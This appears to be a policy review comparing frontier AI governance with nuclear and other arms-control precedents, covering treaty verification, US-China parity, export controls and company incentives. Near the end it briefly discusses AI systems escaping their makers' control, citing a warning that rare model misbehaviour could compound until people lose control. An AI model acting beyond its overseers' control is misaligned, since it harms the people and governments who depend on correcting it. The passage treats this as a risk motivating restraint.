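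*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with four technologies: nuclear power and weapons, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose them because influential people were already proposing to copy their rules, and because they differ from one another. In his view, the right model depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive and reliant on equipment that governments can monitor, an international system like the nuclear one may suit it. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, the rules for genetic engineering may be a better guide.

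The same frontier model can fit both descriptions at different times. Training it is expensive and visible, but the finished model is easy to copy, so nuclear-style controls would work best before training ends. Vermeer's four short histories can illustrate such possibilities but cannot show how often each kind of rule succeeds, and his study covers only generative AI.

Baker asked the narrower question of whether states could verify an AI treaty. He studied three kinds of nuclear agreement, using a textbook, the treaty texts, official reports and a negotiator's account. For each of the main objections that governments might raise to AI inspections, he looked for a nuclear case in which governments had accepted something as bad or worse. For example, a government may not want to reveal where its data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear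 bases were.

Baker concluded that verification could become as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, but only "with certain preparations". Researchers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up the limited first system he recommends. Neither was in place by late 2026. His conclusion covers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, and he set aside other reasons why talks might fail. Early nuclear inspections missed secret facilities several times, but other countries discovered those programmes, or their owners abandoned them, before they produced a bomb. Someone secretly breaking an AI agreement might need only months, which would leave less time to catch a violation that inspectors had missed.

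Governments may be less willing to accept inspections than they once were. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, uses an Uppsala University database to analyse 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. Governments made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

This analysis came out of a two-day research event, concerns military AI, and gives minor agreements the same weight as major ones. It lists SALT among the treaties that built up independent inspection, although the 1972 agreements relied on each side's own satellites. The decline since the 1990s is still hard to dispute, but Wan and colleagues' explanation for it is less convincing. They think verification requires mutual trust when both sides are highly vulnerable, but Washington and Moscow sought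 inspections largely because they did not trust each other. The Center for American Progress argues that US-China talks on AI require mutual self-interest rather than trust, which fits the nuclear record better.

Wan and colleagues suggest that willing countries go ahead without the great powers, as they did with the treaty banning cluster bombs. That treaty attracted 111 signatories, but not the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on frontier AI training might help establish a norm, but it would leave out the United States and China, the two countries whose developers matter most.

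### The case against a nuclear model

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), for three reasons:

- AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of its uses will probably be commercial. Nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly because of weapons, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.
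- Nobody can shut others out of AI by controlling one material. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, China may learn to make its own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.
- Even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

Some would rather copy bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) similarly argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI rivalry is an industrial competition over compute, chip factories, talent and energy. The essays in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also judge traditional arms control unsuitable and propose new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" to separate military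 from civilian applications.

A cartel of that kind would need a line between military and civilian AI, and some critics of the nuclear analogy say that nuclear technology has such a line but AI does not. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the nuclear line was never clear either, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where it lay. Governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation, and adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

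The record supports her, since people chose both the limit on Iran's enrichment and the IAEA's threshold for plutonium. But a kilogram of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1968, while the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. Governments could negotiate a threshold for AI too, but they would have to keep revising it.

Horowitz and Kahn's objections also apply more to nonproliferation than to a pause. They criticise the idea of an agency to stop AI from spreading, which would have to control chips and software worldwide for a very long time. A pause on frontier training would cover only the largest developers and could leave ordinary uses alone.

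Their third reason even makes a pause look easier to sustain. If the value of AI rises gradually, a developer gains little from a small violation, and the others can tolerate imperfect inspections, as the United States and Russia did under New START. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, which they consider unproven, might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. AI would then be more like the bomb, but a pause would be harder to sustain, because a small violation could be enough to win that advantage.

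### Do rivals have to be equal?

Chris McGuire worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration and on AI policy towards China under President Biden. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he argues that rivals limit their most important weapons only when they are already roughly equal overall, or when one of them has decided that it cannot win and that a poor deal is better than none.

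Most of McGuire's examples involve equal limits. For the second situation, he cites the INF Treaty, which required the Soviet Union to give up more missiles than the United States and did not cover American missiles at sea or on aircraft. By then, he writes, Mikhail Gorbachev had concluded that his country could not afford the arms race. McGuire puts American AI companies six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones. He thinks Beijing will reject limits because it still believes it can overtake them.

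McGuire's rule is hard to refute because he uses "parity" loosely. He counts the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a case of parity, even though the United States had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, on the grounds that the treaty restricted both sides identically and both had already tested a great deal. He also explains that treaty differently in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, where he writes that nuclear talks achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments, and that the test ban and a hotline followed within nine months.

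The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal, but his rule does not apply to it because it is not bilateral. According to Hatz, Benjamin Boudreaux and his colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Parity between the superpowers may therefore have helped them offer other countries an unequal deal.

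Hatz also describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace" that would apply a similar bargain to AI. Member countries would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of AI widely, while restricting supplies of chips and other inputs to countries that stayed out. This might attract countries with no frontier developers. China would be harder to persuade, because it has competitive AI companies and would be giving up something it might soon have.

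The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a better test, because it set unequal limits on the most valuable weapon of its day. For every five tons of battleships the United States and Britain could each keep, Japan could keep three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American total and settled for 60. In exchange, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made the smaller Japanese fleet much safer near home.

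Japan knew that American shipyards could outbuild it in an open race, but it was not conceding the contest in its own region. It gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, and the limits ended two years later. The treaty suggests a weaker rule than McGuire's: a trailing power will accept a lower limit if it expects to do worse in a race and the deal gives it something it needs. The arrangement may last only as long as that power's government can tolerate the lower status.

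### Widening the lead first

McGuire concludes that the United States should convince China that it cannot catch up. In his article on the talks, he estimates that China is eight months behind and that much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He says China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. He expects that a frightened Chinese government would then accept a deal in return for even modest limits on American AI, and would keep to it because the United States could use its superior models to detect cheating.

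He rejects the alternatives of letting China catch up or waiting for an AI disaster on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He supports continued talks as long as they cover only safety. At the first US-China dialogue on AI, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

The INF Treaty is the best evidence for this policy, but Soviet economic weakness had built up over decades. The American monopoly of 1946 was the largest lead possible, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. A government that falls behind may decide to steal and spend more.

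A longer lead would also mean a much larger gap in ability. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months in both countries, those of American models would be almost five times as long as those of Chinese models with an eight-month lead, and about 100 times as long with a 24-month lead. A government with that much to lose from a deal would find it harder to offer even modest limits. The policy also takes time to work, and Amodei fears that AI agents could become capable of a major cyberattack within a year.

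In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) agree that pressure is necessary but expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently second. They propose that the United States use the threat of "throttling" to win a mutual agreement, which would give China a reason to sign without accepting defeat.

The United States may already have enough of a lead to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which amounts to a lead of several years, rather than being a few months ahead in research. American companies could therefore run their research below full speed and keep selling AI to customers without falling behind. Parrack assumes that slowing down is good for safety. If the estimate is right, the United States could start slowing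 down now while it negotiates.

Equality between rivals has a drawback too. Hatz summarises a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Two equal rivals might therefore find a treaty easier to accept but take greater risks until they signed it.

Smaller steps do not seem to require equality. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises McGuire for treating talks about risk as arms control negotiations. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the two governments agreed on the channel for AI incidents in September 2026 and planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, although the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

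Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that there is more room for agreements on the use of AI in nuclear forces than on most other AI or nuclear questions. McGuire thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only military area in which both countries would willingly do without the advantages of AI.

### When companies set the pace

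Companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled most of the dangerous nuclear technology when they founded the IAEA in the 1950s. Röhrlich lists this difference among the common objections to the nuclear analogy. But private ownership does not rule out inspection. IAEA inspectors check privately owned power stations, and Baker points out that nuclear verification already has to cover companies as well as governments.

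Companies can make some first moves more easily than governments can. Anthropic could invite outside evaluators without waiting for China, and the evaluators would see trade secrets rather than missile bases. A government can also limit its own companies by law without a treaty or a rival's consent.

Restraint is harder to sustain in AI because slowing down costs a company money, whereas a government saves money when it stops testing bombs. In September 2026, OpenAI was under pressure both to be cautious and to grow. Basu reports that Sam Altman put off selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who put in that much expect growth, and competition law discourages AI companies from agreeing with each other to give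 up some of it.

Chip makers have even less reason to want a pause, since they would lose sales and might gain nothing. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) considers a pause unenforceable without control of the chip supply chain. He reports that the total capacity of AI chips has grown by more than 300 percent a year since 2022. The White House accord that Nvidia signed in September did not commit it to a slowdown.

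The Center for American Progress warns that important participants may not take pacing AI development seriously until Washington or Beijing makes it a priority. An AI company that already wants to slow down may then welcome binding rules, as suppliers of synthetic DNA do, because the rules would also slow its competitors.

### A danger to its own maker

A nuclear weapon mainly threatens its owner's enemies, whereas a country that lost control of its own AI would also harm itself. A country therefore has a reason to hold back even if it does not trust its rival. Anthropic warned in June that rare misbehaviour in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people "lose control of them".

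The nearest precedents are biological weapons, which Nixon called potentially uncontrollable, and mirror life. Holding back meant giving up little in both cases, because neither had much use. A government that gives up AI progress also gives up medicines, economic growth and military strength, so it would have to be much more certain of the danger.

Vermeer considers consensus on norms essential to governing any technology, and AI has had no event like Hiroshima to produce that consensus. Röhrlich notes that even Hiroshima did not simply convince world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling behind than about dangerous models, partly because they never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. But he thinks the US and Chinese governments share one fear, that terrorists or other groups might use AI to make a biological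 weapon.

Fear of losing control may also fade at different times in different countries. During the Cold War, each superpower remained vulnerable to the other's missiles, and no discovery by its own scientists removed that danger. But a government can stop fearing its own AI as soon as its engineers say they can control it. If one government was persuaded first, rightly or wrongly, it would want to resume development while the other still wanted to wait. The two governments would therefore need to agree in advance on how to test whether a system is safe.

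Sharing safety research could help them reach the same view at the same time. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. More complex technologies required closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Methods for controlling AI would probably raise the same difficulty, since explaining how to control a model can reveal how it works. Safety research can also weaken the motive for restraint. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, investment in safety sometimes increases overall risk because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.
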